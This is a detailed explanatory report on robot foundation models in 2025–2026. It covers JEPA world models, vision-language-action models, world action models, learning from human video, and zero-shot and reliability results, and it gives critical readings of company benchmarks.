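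| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the gripper to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

Each figure covers only 20 attempts, and V-JEPA 2 did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, even though the longer task includes a grasp. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but V-JEPA 2's lead over Octo at picking up and placing objects is too large to be luck.

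The researchers also did much of the planning themselves. For picking and placing, they supplied three photographs, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. They also tried different camera positions by hand until one worked. Assran and colleagues say that planning such a task without intermediate photographs requires looking further ahead, which lets errors build up and makes the number of possible plans grow very quickly.

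The V-JEPA 2 paper also tested Cosmos, Nvidia's video generator, as a world model for the same arm. With Cosmos, the arm took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2, and never completed a pick-and-place task. This supports LeCun's claim that generating video is a wasteful way to plan. The comparison wasn't quite even, though, because Cosmos was so slow that the planner could try only a tenth as many actions in each round.

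Meta continued this work with a larger model. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors with up to 8 billion weights on about 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. Prediction error fell smoothly as training computation increased, and models with lower error planned better. Models with at least 2 billion weights kept the gripper closed after grasping an object, while smaller ones often opened it by accident and dropped the object. RoboJEPA can also plan from a single photograph of the final goal. Scale made these world models more robust, as Betker expected, but they use an architecture that LeCun proposed as an alternative to the kind of model Betker had in mind.

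### What AMI Labs has published

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, or AMI Labs, which announced in March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* noted that the company had no product or research result at the time. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, called it a very ambitious project because it "starts with fundamental research", and said that it was not the kind of start-up that could release a product in three months, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. But LeCun said that it would release its first models "quickly", SiliconANGLE (2026) reported.

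By December 2026, AMI's most substantial publication seems to have been an October paper on longer plans. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models, with the top one predicting furthest ahead and in the least detail. Each model's plan sets a nearer goal for the model below it, and the bottom model chooses the actual movements. Similarly, a person crossing a city decides first to go to the station, then which street to take, and then where to put her feet.

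The researchers tested this on a simulated four-legged "ant" that must navigate a maze using camera images. The upper models represented the ant's location but lost the details of its leg positions. A single world model reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while three stacked models reached it in 73% and needed less computation for planning. Part of the gain came from giving each level its own representation. When all the levels shared one, the success rate was only a little over half as high.

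The method did not help everywhere. Four levels did worse than three in the maze, and three did badly at pushing a block, probably because the training recordings for that task were too short. Zhang and colleagues also trained the system on video of real robots, but they evaluated those plans only against recordings. AMI has a promising answer to the problem that V-JEPA 2's developers solved with extra photographs, but has not yet shown that it works on a physical robot.

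A follow-up from November, *CriticJEPA* (2026), keeps H-JEPA's world models unchanged and trains other networks to propose plans, so the world models mainly have to evaluate them. This raised the success rate in the maze and reduced the computation needed for planning. In LeCun's terms, a fast Mode-1 process suggests actions and a slower Mode-2 process checks them.

Before H-JEPA, most papers by AMI's researchers listed their earlier employers, according to French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026). The newsletter also counts RoboJEPA as AMI's work, but RoboJEPA's authors did that work at Meta. One of the earlier papers describes LeWorldModel, a JEPA with only about 15 million weights that learns directly from pixels. French Tech Journal credits it to LeCun, Lucas Maes and collaborators at Meta and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. AMI does not appear to have released a product. Michael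 Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

### Whether good prediction means understanding

Video models can generate realistic footage that breaks the laws of physics. Physics-IQ, a test that Saman Motamed and colleagues published in January 2025, measures this with film of real events such as falling dominoes. A model gets the beginning of an event and has to generate the rest. The researchers filmed each event twice, and a model would score 100% if its video matched the real one as closely as the two recordings matched each other. The best of the eight models scored below 30%. OpenAI's Sora made some of the most realistic videos but had one of the lowest scores, so realism was a poor guide to physical accuracy.

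In another test, a model answers the same question about two nearly identical videos. The correct answer differs between them, and the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both, so guessing scores about 25%. V-JEPA 2, combined with a language model, scored 44.5%, while people score about 93%. All these results are from 2025, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. Google DeepMind's page on Genie 4 has many demonstrations but no score on a physics test.

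Vafa and colleagues designed a stricter test based on the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where they would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also covers tides and falling apples:

F = Gm₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that predicts orbits might have learned something like Newton's law, or only the shapes that orbits tend to have.

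The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not encountered before. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the network had been using Newton's law, but its forces were badly wrong. When a program searched for a formula that fitted them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one sample, the force depended on cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which makes no physical sense. The search found the correct law every time when it used forces from a simple predictor that received the true masses, positions and speeds.

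The test is somewhat unfair because the network needs the planet's mass, m₁, to get the force right, and the positions contain very little information about it. A planet's orbit depends almost entirely on the sun's mass and hardly at all on its own mass. But this can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out the distance r, which the network could work out directly from the positions.

Models don't always fail this way. Vafa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network whose designers had built in Newton's laws of motion recovered his law of gravity from data on orbits. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up to their experiment, also argues that built-in assumptions guide which world model a transformer learns. A model that predicts accurately may therefore have learned the real law, but accurate prediction doesn't guarantee it.

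### Steering with the wrong law

A robot may not need to know the true laws of physics. To plan, it needs predictions that are good enough to rank its options, and it can correct small mistakes each time it observes the result. For centuries, sailors navigated by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, a model that works very well for that purpose.

V-JEPA 2 illustrates how inaccurate predictions can still guide a robot arm close to its goal. In one test, the arm should have moved about 10 centimetres, but the model's predictions favoured a movement of about 5 centimetres in the same direction. If the arm covered half of the remaining distance at every step, it would be about 6 millimetres from the goal after four steps, even though each movement would be too short. RoboJEPA's results also support the practical view, since its developers could use a model's prediction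 error to forecast how well it would plan, without checking whether it had discovered any physical laws.

This reply is convincing for familiar tasks that allow frequent correction, but weaker for general intelligence, which requires a system to cope with conditions that are new to it. The sailors' sphere, for example, would not help anyone send a probe to Mars. In the Othello experiments, the networks that relied more on the true state of the board and less on shortcuts were also better at learning new tasks about it, such as working out which player had more pieces.

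How accurate a world model needs to be also depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Betker's claim that existing world models are good enough is most plausible when an agent can see the result of an action and try again, while LeCun's doubts are more convincing when the first attempt has to work. A robot that reaches 5 centimetres short can reach again, but if it misjudges how far a glass can stick out over the edge of a table, the glass falls and breaks.

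## How a language model is made to move a robot

V-JEPA 2's planner was slow because it had to search for every movement. Most robot models are instead policies, which compute the next movement directly from a camera image and an instruction, such as "put the cup in the sink". Developers usually start from a language model that can also process images, since it has already learned what cups and sinks look like. But such a model produces only text, not the numbers required to control motors.

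### Movements written as tokens

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) got round this by writing the numbers as text. They called the result a vision-language-action model, or VLA. It describes each movement with eight values: how far the robot's hand should move in three directions, how far it should turn about three axes, how wide the gripper should open, and whether the task is finished. They divided the range of each value except the last into 256 equal bins and gave each bin its own token.

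Suppose the hand can move up to 40 mm forwards or backwards in one step. Each bin then covers 80 ÷ 256 = 0.31 mm, and bin 192 means about 20 mm forwards. The software gives the model the latest camera image and asks what action the robot should take to put the cup in the sink. The model writes eight tokens, and the software turns them back into distances and angles. An ordinary controller works out how to turn each joint to get the hand there and drives the motors. Then the camera takes another picture and the cycle repeats. While the robot is working, the software lets the model choose only among action tokens, so it can't reply with ordinary text.

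The robot data came from 13 robots operating in an office kitchen over 17 months. Brohan and colleagues mixed it with the web images and text that the model had originally learned from, which worked better than training on robot data alone. The web data helped the finished model follow commands that appeared nowhere in the robot data, such as putting an object on a particular number, but the model could only use physical skills it had learned from the robot data.

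*OpenVLA* (2024) applied the same method to a smaller, freely available model with 7 billion weights, trained on about 970,000 demonstrations from many laboratories. It also ignored the most extreme 1% of values at each end when setting the range the bins cover, because a single faulty recording could otherwise widen every bin. If a recording contained a jump of half a metre in each direction, for example, 256 equal bins would have to cover a whole metre, and each would be almost 4 mm wide.

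OpenVLA also shrinks each camera image to 224 × 224 pixels. If the image shows a metre of worktop, each pixel covers about 4.5 mm, so the image can be much coarser than the model's action bins. The developers tried larger images, but training took three times as long and performance on their tasks did not improve.

Speed is a bigger problem than precision, since the network has to run once for every token. The largest version of RT-2, with 55 billion weights, produced one to three movements per second, and a version with 5 billion produced about five. OpenVLA produced about six on a powerful desktop graphics card, or roughly 42 tokens per second. A robot with two arms might need 50 movements per second, each made up of 14 numbers, or 700 tokens per second. Later methods such as FAST compress a sequence of movements before turning it into tokens, so the model has fewer tokens to generate.

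### Movements generated all at once

A network can also output the numbers directly. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes a version of OpenVLA in which a small network that produces continuous values replaces the layer that chose tokens. According to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), the model in that work also computes many values in parallel instead of one after another.

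A network that predicts a single best movement can fail when its training examples show different movements for the same situation. Suppose a kettle stands between the cup and the sink, and half of the demonstrators went round it on the left and half on the right. A network trained to minimise its average squared error would predict a path between the two, and the robot would hit the kettle.

Flow matching avoids this by learning to turn random numbers into one of the movements that people might have made. The start-up Physical Intelligence used it in π0, a model it announced in October 2024. In training, the software takes a recorded movement A and some random noise ε with the same number of values, and mixes them:

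A_τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (the recorded movement). The network v receives the mixture and what the robot observes, o, which includes the camera images, the instruction and the positions of the joints. Training adjusts it to minimise the average of

‖v(A_τ, o, τ) − (A − ε)‖².

The network learns which way to push a partly random movement to make it more like a real one. If the recorded value is 20 mm and the noise is −10 mm, the mixture at τ = 0.4 is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2 mm, and the correct push is 20 − (−10) = 30 mm.

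To produce a new movement, the software starts with fresh noise and applies the network's push in small steps. With ten steps and a constant push of 30, a value that starts at −10 mm moves 3 mm each time and ends at 20 mm. If the demonstrators went both ways round the kettle, the first pushes are a compromise between the two routes. Once the movement leans slightly to one side, though, the network pushes it further that way. The random start therefore determines which way the arm goes, and the arm rarely takes a path in between.

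Only a small part of π0 has to run at each of the ten steps, which saves time. A vision-language model with about 3 billion weights processes the images and the instruction once, and an "action expert" with about 300 million weights uses the results to do the ten steps. *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026) describes an open robot model that also uses flow matching, and notes that most VLAs build on vision-language models with 2 to 4 billion weights. DeepSeek's base model has 671 billion, so a robot may be much worse than a leading chatbot at understanding complicated instructions.

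### Chunks, and what happens while the model computes

π0 generates a chunk of 50 movements at once. A robot that makes 50 movements per second spends 20 milliseconds on each, so the chunk lasts one second. Writing the same chunk as tokens, at seven per movement, would take 350 tokens, and at OpenVLA's speed that would take more than eight seconds.

Chunks create a timing problem. Suppose a model takes 124 milliseconds to compute one and the robot makes a movement every 20 milliseconds. The robot could make about six movements in that time. If it waits, it freezes for about an eighth of a second between chunks. If it continues the previous chunk, the first six movements of the new one are out of date when they arrive, and the software has to skip them. The new chunk may also conflict with what the arm has done in the meantime, for example by passing the kettle on the right when the arm has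 already started to pass it on the left.

In 2025, Kevin Black and colleagues at Physical Intelligence published a way to join chunks smoothly. The software treats as fixed the movements the robot will make while the new chunk is being computed, and uses flow matching to generate the rest of the chunk so that it continues from them. The robot therefore does not need to stop, and it is less likely to change direction abruptly.

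A long chunk also delays the robot's reactions. If the cup slips after a tenth of a second, the robot carries out the rest of a one-second chunk as if it were still holding the cup. π0 therefore carries out only 25 of its 50 movements on robots that run at this speed, then takes new pictures and computes another chunk. Even so, up to half a second can pass before the robot responds to the slip.

### Two halves named after System 1 and System 2

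A robot needs fast reactions to catch a slipping cup, but working out which cup somebody means benefits from a large, slow network. In early 2025, two companies built robot models with a separate part for each job and named the parts after psychology's System 1 and System 2. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, announced Helix in February, and Nvidia announced GR00T N1 in March.

| | Helix | GR00T N1 |
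|---|---|---|
| "System 2" | 7 billion weights, runs 7–9 times per second | 1.3 billion weights, runs about 10 times per second |
| "System 1" | 80 million weights, 200 movements per second | about 0.9 billion weights, 120 movements per second |
| What passes between them | One list of numbers that summarises the scene and the instruction | Many lists of numbers, for the parts of the image and the words |

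In Helix, the slow half processes the camera image and the instruction and keeps updating its summary. The fast half combines the latest summary with newer images and controls the robot's head, torso, wrists and fingers. If somebody moves the cup, the fast half can correct the reach at once, even though the summary is about a tenth of a second old. Figure trained the two halves together, so the slow half learned to put what the fast half needed into the summary. During training, Figure also added a delay between the two halves' inputs to match the delay on a real robot.

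GR00T N1 passes more detail from its slow half to its fast half. It takes numbers from a middle layer of the slow half, because Nvidia found that these gave better results than numbers from the last layer and took less time to compute. The fast half then uses flow matching to turn them into chunks of 16 movements.

The slow half of each model interprets the image and the instruction but doesn't deliberate. It runs once, produces its numbers and starts again with the next image. It uses the same amount of computation for "Put the cup in the sink" whether the sink is empty or holds a stack of plates that has to be moved first. Because it runs eight times per second, each run takes at most about an eighth of a second, which is slow for controlling a robot but far less time than a reasoning model usually takes. As AI researchers use the terms, both halves of Helix and GR00T N1 are System 1. Despite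 their labels, these models therefore don't show that robots have acquired the deliberate reasoning that Betker asked for.

### Robot models that reason in words

A robot model can deliberate by writing useful text before it moves. RT-2 could already do this in a simple form after Brohan and colleagues trained it to write a short plan before its action tokens. It could choose a rock as an improvised hammer and an energy drink for someone who was tired. The reasoning only determined what to grasp, and the movement was an ordinary grasp in both cases.

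Google DeepMind made written reasoning a central part of Gemini Robotics 1.5, which it announced in September 2025. In the company's example of sorting laundry by colour, the model first writes that white clothes go in one bin and coloured clothes in the other, then that it should next put a red sweater in the bin for colours. It may also write that it should pull the sweater closer to make it easier to pick up. It then produces the movements. Unlike Helix, it can write more when a task needs more steps, and an engineer can read what it wrote. Google DeepMind paired it with a separate planning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, and released version 1.6 of that planner in April 2026.

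Written reasoning is better suited to planning a task than to specifying the movements. Writing "tip the water out before lifting the cup over the laptop" could keep the robot from damaging the laptop, but the same network still has to produce the fifty hand positions directly, because no sentence contains them. The arm may also have to wait while the model writes, and, as the experiments with hints showed, written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the model's choice.

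A model can also reason about space instead of writing sentences, as the MolmoAct models from Ai2, a research institute in Seattle, do. The first version, in 2025, estimated the depth of the scene and then sketched the hand's path across the image before it produced any movements. MolmoAct 2 reasons adaptively in three dimensions, which Ai2 says improves both performance and interpretability. A sketched path seems more useful than a sentence for guiding the hand around a kettle, and engineers can check the path before the arm moves.

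### Predicting the scene along with the movement

A vision-language model learns to describe pictures. It may learn to recognize a full cup near the edge of a table, but it gets little direct practice at predicting how the picture will change after somebody nudges the cup. In 2026, many developers turned to models that had already learned this kind of prediction from video. A world action model starts from a video generator or another world model, and predicts both how the scene will change and which movements the robot should make.

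Nvidia's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* traces the idea to UniPi, a 2023 system whose developers had to train a video generator from scratch. Most robotics laboratories could not afford to do that. By 2026, these laboratories could download a strong video generator and adapt it instead.

One way to get movements from a video generator is to have it produce a video of the task first. Given a picture of the kitchen and the instruction, it generates a short clip of the robot putting the cup in the sink. An inverse dynamics model then works out which movements would produce that clip. This reverses the trolley example. Given two states, such as standing still at 0 metres and moving at 1 m/s at the 1-metre mark a second later, the model infers that the action was +1. It doesn't need the instruction as input, because the clip already shows the robot carrying it out. 1X's *From Video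 to Action* describes this method for the company's humanoid robot NEO and adds a step that averages several estimates to make the movements smoother.

Other models generate the video and the movements together. DreamZero, which Nvidia built on a video generator with 14 billion weights, starts with noise for both and cleans them up in the same steps. Nvidia's later Cosmos 3 policy also outputs movements along with a video of what the robot's cameras should record if it makes them. According to Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs*, the smaller version runs on a computer inside the robot and computes 32 movements at a time, which the robot carries out at 15 per second, so each batch lasts about two seconds. Nvidia's *What Is a World Action Model?* points out that predicted video also makes mistakes easier to diagnose. If the video shows the gripper closing beside the cup, the prediction was wrong, but if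 it shows a perfect grasp and the real gripper misses, the fault is in the movements.

Generating video is slow, however, and the robot doesn't need the pictures. A model called Fast-WAM learns to predict video in training but skips this step when it controls a robot. Nvidia reports that in simulated tests it performed almost as well as a similar model that generates video, and ran several times faster. If that result also holds for real robots, most of the benefit of video prediction comes from what the network learns in training, not from generating video before each movement. *OpenWAM*, a framework from Stanford, may help settle this because it lets researchers use one architecture to generate video first, movements first or both together.

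The video-generation company Runway released one of these models, Praxis-1, on 30 September 2026. Like a VLA such as π0, it takes camera images, the state of the robot and a task, and predicts movements. Unlike π0, it started from the video training behind Runway's general world models, which is supposed to have taught it how objects behave and how tasks unfold. Anyone can download the weights, but developers have to train the model further for each new type of robot.

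Nvidia's researchers also tried Google's video generator Veo 3.1 without giving it any robot training. They gave it one picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing down the lever and then picking up an orange. The arm moved smoothly to the right objects in the right order, but it didn't push the lever all the way down. Its two-fingered gripper also turned into a four-fingered hand, and the arm turned into a different robot's. An inverse dynamics model can't infer much about how to move the real robot from fingers that robot doesn't have, so developers still need recordings of their own robot.

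Whether this approach beats VLAs remains unclear. Nvidia calls the supposed advantages hypotheses that nobody has tested in clean, matched comparisons, and predicts that the best approach will probably combine the two. π0.7, a more recent model from Physical Intelligence, already does so to some extent. Another network generates a picture of the next goal, such as the cup resting in the sink, and the VLA produces the movements to reach it.

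Nvidia's *Beyond VLAs* makes a stronger claim with weak evidence. It compares two Cosmos 3 policies that received the same robot training, but one had already learned from many kinds of action data. That policy succeeded more often in simulation (36.8% against 28.1%), and Nvidia calls this "clear evidence" that the improvement comes from the architecture. But the difference it describes is in the earlier training, so the result mostly supports using more varied action data.

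World action models don't necessarily deliberate either. Unlike the planner used with V-JEPA 2, a basic world action model generates only one future and carries it out. If the arm knocks over the kettle in that future, the model doesn't compare it with a safer one. Nvidia's Cosmos Policy can compare futures because it also predicts how good each outcome would be, but generating several futures for every chunk makes the speed problem worse.

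### Learning to move from video of people

Recording robot movements usually requires teleoperation, in which a person drives the robot remotely. This is slow and expensive, and recording stops when the robot breaks. People wash dishes, cook and fold laundry all day, and a head-mounted camera can record their hands. But these videos contain no motor commands, and human hands differ from robot grippers.

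The simplest way to use video is to learn only what it shows. *RynnVLA-001* (2025) describes a model that first learned to predict the next frames in 12 million first-person clips of people handling things. This taught it what happens when, for example, a hand closes around a cup, but not how to move a robot. Its developers therefore trained it to connect the images to human hand movements before training it on robot data.

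Software can also estimate the missing movements. A program can track where a person's wrist goes in a video and how far apart the thumb and index finger are. Developers can treat the wrist as the robot's wrist and the gap between the fingers as the opening of its gripper, so a video of someone picking up a cup becomes a rough recording of a robot doing it. *EgoExo WM*, by Tran, Martín-Martín and Grauman, extends this to ordinary video filmed from across the room, which shows the whole body. It uses the person's changing pose as the action and converts the picture to a first-person view.

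A third method doesn't need anyone to define movements in advance. One network compares two video frames and encodes the change between them as a single code from a short list. Another network receives only the earlier frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame. With only 32 possible codes, a code is far too small to contain the later frame, so it has to capture what the second network can't predict from the earlier one, which is often what the hand did. One code may come to stand for "reach forwards" and another for "close the fingers". Researchers call these codes latent actions. A model can learn to predict them from huge amounts of video, and then needs only a modest amount of robot data to learn which motor commands correspond to them.

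*GR00T N1* (2025) used latent actions to label human video, along with an inverse dynamics model that inferred movements from clips with no record of them. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT also used latent actions in its 2025 model GO-1. *DreamDojo* (2026) describes a world model that learned latent actions from 44,000 hours of first-person video, using continuous numbers instead of a fixed list of codes. The method has a weakness with head-mounted cameras, because turning the head changes the whole picture and a latent action may describe that change instead of what the wearer's hands did.

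DYNA-2, which the start-up Dyna Robotics (2026) announced in August, takes human video furthest. The company says it trained the model on more than a million hours of first-person video and can teach a robot a new task with a few hours of extra training. Although its press release contrasts "pure video" with scarce action data, DYNA-2 learns to predict the next action as well as the next frame, according to Electronics For You's *Humanoid Robots Learn Physical Skills From Human Videos*. It presumably gets those actions from estimates of how people's hands moved. *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that in Dyna's own tests on two-armed robots, run before the model had trained on any robot data, scores rose with the amount of training video.

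### What grippers and gloves record

Even a perfect hand tracker can't recover everything from video. A cup hides the fingers behind it, and someone holding an egg gently looks much the same as someone about to crack it.

Handheld grippers solve part of this problem. A person picks things up with a gripper like the robot's that has a camera attached. Software can work out how the gripper moved from shifts in the camera's view, and can also measure how far it opened. Because the grippers match, there is no need to translate a human hand's movements into a robot hand's. The person can also work in any kitchen, with no robot present. Researchers at Stanford, Columbia and Toyota introduced a popular version, the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), in 2024.

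*Xiaomi-Robotics-1* describes a model that learned mainly from such recordings. Software labelled them with descriptions of how the scene changed, for example that a cup moved from the table to the sink. Later training taught the model to follow commands and control several kinds of robot. But a person using a two-fingered gripper can't demonstrate how to button a shirt with five fingers.

Data gloves are more useful for robots with hands. Sensors in the glove record how each finger bends, even when the camera can't see it, and some gloves also measure pressure at the fingertips. That could help with the egg, if the robot has touch sensors too. Sunday Robotics made gloves with the same shape as its robot's hand, so people could demonstrate only grips that the robot can copy. The drawback of gloves and grippers is that people have to wear or carry special equipment, while a head-mounted camera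 can record them doing their normal work.

*Smooth Exponentials for Robotics* (Jang, 2026) describes how companies combine these sources. They use first-person video the most, data from handheld grippers less, and teleoperation data less still. They finish with a few hours of careful demonstrations on the robot that will do the job. Jang, a roboticist, used to think home robots would need millions of hours of teleoperation in customers' homes. He now thinks a model can learn most of what it needs from people, and use a small amount of robot data to learn to control a particular machine.

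## How well robots do tasks they were not trained on

If Jang is right that robots can learn most of what they need from people, a robot should be able to do jobs that nobody has driven it through. Until recently, developers seldom tested this. They usually trained a general model further on each test task before reporting its score, as *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) points out, so the score combined the model's existing ability with the effect of the extra training. In autumn 2026, several companies published results without that extra training.

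Companies use "zero-shot" for several kinds of new situation. A robot that has learned to fold towels in a laboratory may have to fold a towel larger than any in its training data, work in a stranger's bedroom, or tie up a bin bag, a task it has not been taught. Tying the bag is usually much harder than coping with a new towel.

### What the companies reported

Nvidia presented its model GR00T 2 at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2026. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026), the company's announcement, described the field as shifting from teaching robots to walk to teaching them finer work, such as aligning gears and connecting cables. Nvidia trained GR00T 2 on 402,730 hours of video from people wearing head-mounted cameras, 10,184 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation.

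According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026), Nvidia tested its model on 50 tasks the robot had not practised. The robot succeeded in 40% of attempts on average and completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The average rose to 71% with one demonstration per task and 95% with five. Five demonstrations were less than three minutes of robot data, and the extra training took about half an hour on a single gaming graphics card.

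These figures overstate the model's ability, because Nvidia picked the 50 tasks from those on which the model had succeeded more than 80% of the time after five demonstrations. The average after five demonstrations was therefore almost certain to be at least 80%. The zero-shot figure is probably too high as well, since a model is likely to learn a task quickly if it can already partly do it. How much too high depends on how many tasks Nvidia dropped. If Nvidia had tried 100 tasks, and the model had succeeded only 10% of the time zero-shot on the 50 dropped tasks, the zero-shot average over all 100 would have been 25%.

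The speed of learning is still impressive. By Chollet's definition, a system is more intelligent if it gains skill from less experience, and three minutes is very little. A factory that needs a robot to do one job all year would also get more use from a model that learns the job in half an hour than from one with a slightly better zero-shot score. But Nvidia removed the tasks that the model learned slowly, so it is impossible to tell how often three minutes would be enough.

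Nvidia had earlier reported zero-shot scores of 0% for GR00T N1 and 15% for its successor, N1.5, at handling unfamiliar objects. The 40% score came from a different test, so the rise from 15% doesn't measure progress, though some of it surely reflects better models.

LiberAI (2026) had GPT-6 propose 60 tasks and tried its model Liber-0 ten times on each. Liber-0 had trained on robot data, but not on robot demonstrations of these tasks. LiberAI reported success in 36.0% of the 600 attempts. The rate was 63.5% for picking things up and placing them, 34.0% for other kinds of handling, and 10.5% for a group of long or especially difficult tasks.

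The Chinese company X Square Robot let evaluators choose the tasks for WALL-OSS-1.0, which scored 55.1% on 312 of them. Letting evaluators choose guards against the kind of selection that makes Nvidia's result hard to interpret, and 312 is an unusually large number of tasks. But it doesn't necessarily make the test harder. Evaluators may well suggest picking something up, and Liber-0's score on such tasks was six times its score on the hardest group. The previous version of X Square's model faced only 17 tasks, and its developers reported "task progress", which gives credit for partly finished work.

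*A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes how Figure took its humanoid robot, Figure 03, to 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco, where it tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels. With the new Helix 2.5 model, the robot completed the whole task in 56% of attempts. An otherwise identical system without the new pretraining on recordings of people did so in 8%, and this comparison is more informative than the 56% alone. Figure had trained the robot to do these household jobs, so only the homes, furniture and objects were new.

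| Model | What was unfamiliar | Size of test | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T 2 | The task | 50 tasks | 40% |
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | The task | 312 tasks | 55.1% |
| Liber-0 | The task | 60 tasks, 600 attempts | 36.0% |
| Helix 2.5 | The home and its contents | 30 homes | 56% |

All four results come from the companies that built the models. Each company used its own robots, tasks and rules for counting a success, so the results can't be used to rank the models. They suggest that a good robot model in late 2026 failed at roughly half of the tasks that were new to it, and far more often when the task was long.

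### Tests with common rules

RoboArena, which Pranav Atreya, Karl Pertsch and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares models on the same type of robot arm. An evaluator chooses any task and sets it up, runs two models without knowing which is which, and records which did better. In the first round, evaluators at seven academic institutions ran more than 600 comparisons of seven models, and a version of π0 ranked first. Chelsea Finn and Sergey Levine, who co-wrote the RoboArena paper, also co-founded Physical Intelligence, which made π0, but blind testing leaves little room for favouritism.

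A buyer can't tell from a ranking whether the best model is good enough. A model could win every comparison without completing the task, for example by dropping a cup slightly nearer to the sink than the other models do.

The BEHAVIOR challenge, which Stanford researchers ran in 2025, tested robots on longer household jobs in simulation. Teams received 10,000 demonstrations of 50 tasks, and the winning team scored about 26%, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. That result is old for a fast-moving field. The teams had also trained on all 50 tasks, so the challenge did not test unfamiliar ones, but the result suggests that length was a serious problem even when the job was familiar.

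Other simulated tests include RoboLab-120, with 120 tasks, and DexBench, which Nvidia released with GR00T 2. SBS's *엔비디아, 2세대 로봇 두뇌 공개…"시연 5번에 95% 성공"* reports that Nvidia developed DexBench with the Korean start-up RLWRLD and that its 15 tasks are set in shops, warehouses, factories and hospitality. Researchers can repeat a simulated test exactly, which is nearly impossible with real cups and towels. But a model may fail in simulation because the images or physics differ from those it learned from. It may also succeed in simulation and then fail with a real cable that bends in a way the simulator doesn't reproduce.

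### Ten steps in a row

A robot that gets half of its tasks right is much less than half as useful as one that gets them all right, because somebody has to watch it. Longer jobs are more likely to fail, as the Tower of Hanoi was with more discs. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of n successes in a row is pⁿ.

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
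|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

At 95% per step, a robot finishes a ten-step job only 60% of the time. To finish nine jobs in ten, it needs about 99% per step, which means cutting its errors from one in 20 to one in 100. Liber-0's results are roughly what this arithmetic predicts. Five simple placements in a row at 63.5% each would succeed 0.635⁵ = 10.3% of the time, close to its 10.5% on the hardest group. (That group also includes short tasks that are simply difficult, so the agreement is partly luck.)

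The calculation assumes that every mistake ruins the job, but a robot that notices a mistake can often try again. Suppose it notices 80% of its failures and gets one more attempt at each. Its success rate per step rises from 95% to

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 98.8%,

and it now finishes 89% of ten-step jobs. Noticing mistakes can therefore help as much as making far fewer of them. GR00T 2 is weak here. Infobae reports that it sometimes misses subtle errors, such as a screw that has turned only halfway.

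Trying again doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot capabilities for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) give this as one reason why cooking is so far from solved. They found robots that could grill meat or make a sandwich, but none that had attempted a complete pasta dish or salad.

A household robot that attempts 20 jobs a day with a 56% success rate would leave about nine of them unfinished. At 99%, it would fail about once every five days. Many people would probably tolerate that if the robot left a sock on the floor, but not if it dropped a pan of hot oil.

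Short tests can't establish reliability at this level. A smaller version of GR00T 2 served popcorn in all 48 of its trials, but a robot that failed 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. To rule out a failure rate of 1% with the same confidence, Nvidia would have needed about 300 successes in a row.

### Robots that already do paid work

Robots in commercial use are far more reliable than those in the zero-shot tests, mainly because their owners give them a narrow range of tasks. Rivière and Denain collected the published figures in February 2026.

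| Work | Reported reliability |
|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics, folding napkins for 24 hours | 99.4% of more than 850, with no human intervention |
| Dyna Robotics, folding towels for commercial clients | Clients accepted 99% of more than 200,000 |
| CATL, connecting cables to battery packs | 99%, by the company's own account |
| Picking and unloading goods in warehouses | Over 99%, possibly 99.9%, according to roboticists |

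The towel result is especially good evidence because it covers three months of work for ten clients. At a 99% acceptance rate, up to 2,000 towels were still not good enough. The acceptance rate also measures folding quality, not how often a person had to help. Intervention rates are harder to find. Loki Robotics says its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts for more than six months, but also that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stores goods, calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle.

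Fox reports that Figure's earlier robot handled more than 90,000 components at BMW's factory in Spartanburg and contributed to over 30,000 cars. These totals don't show how often a person had to intervene.

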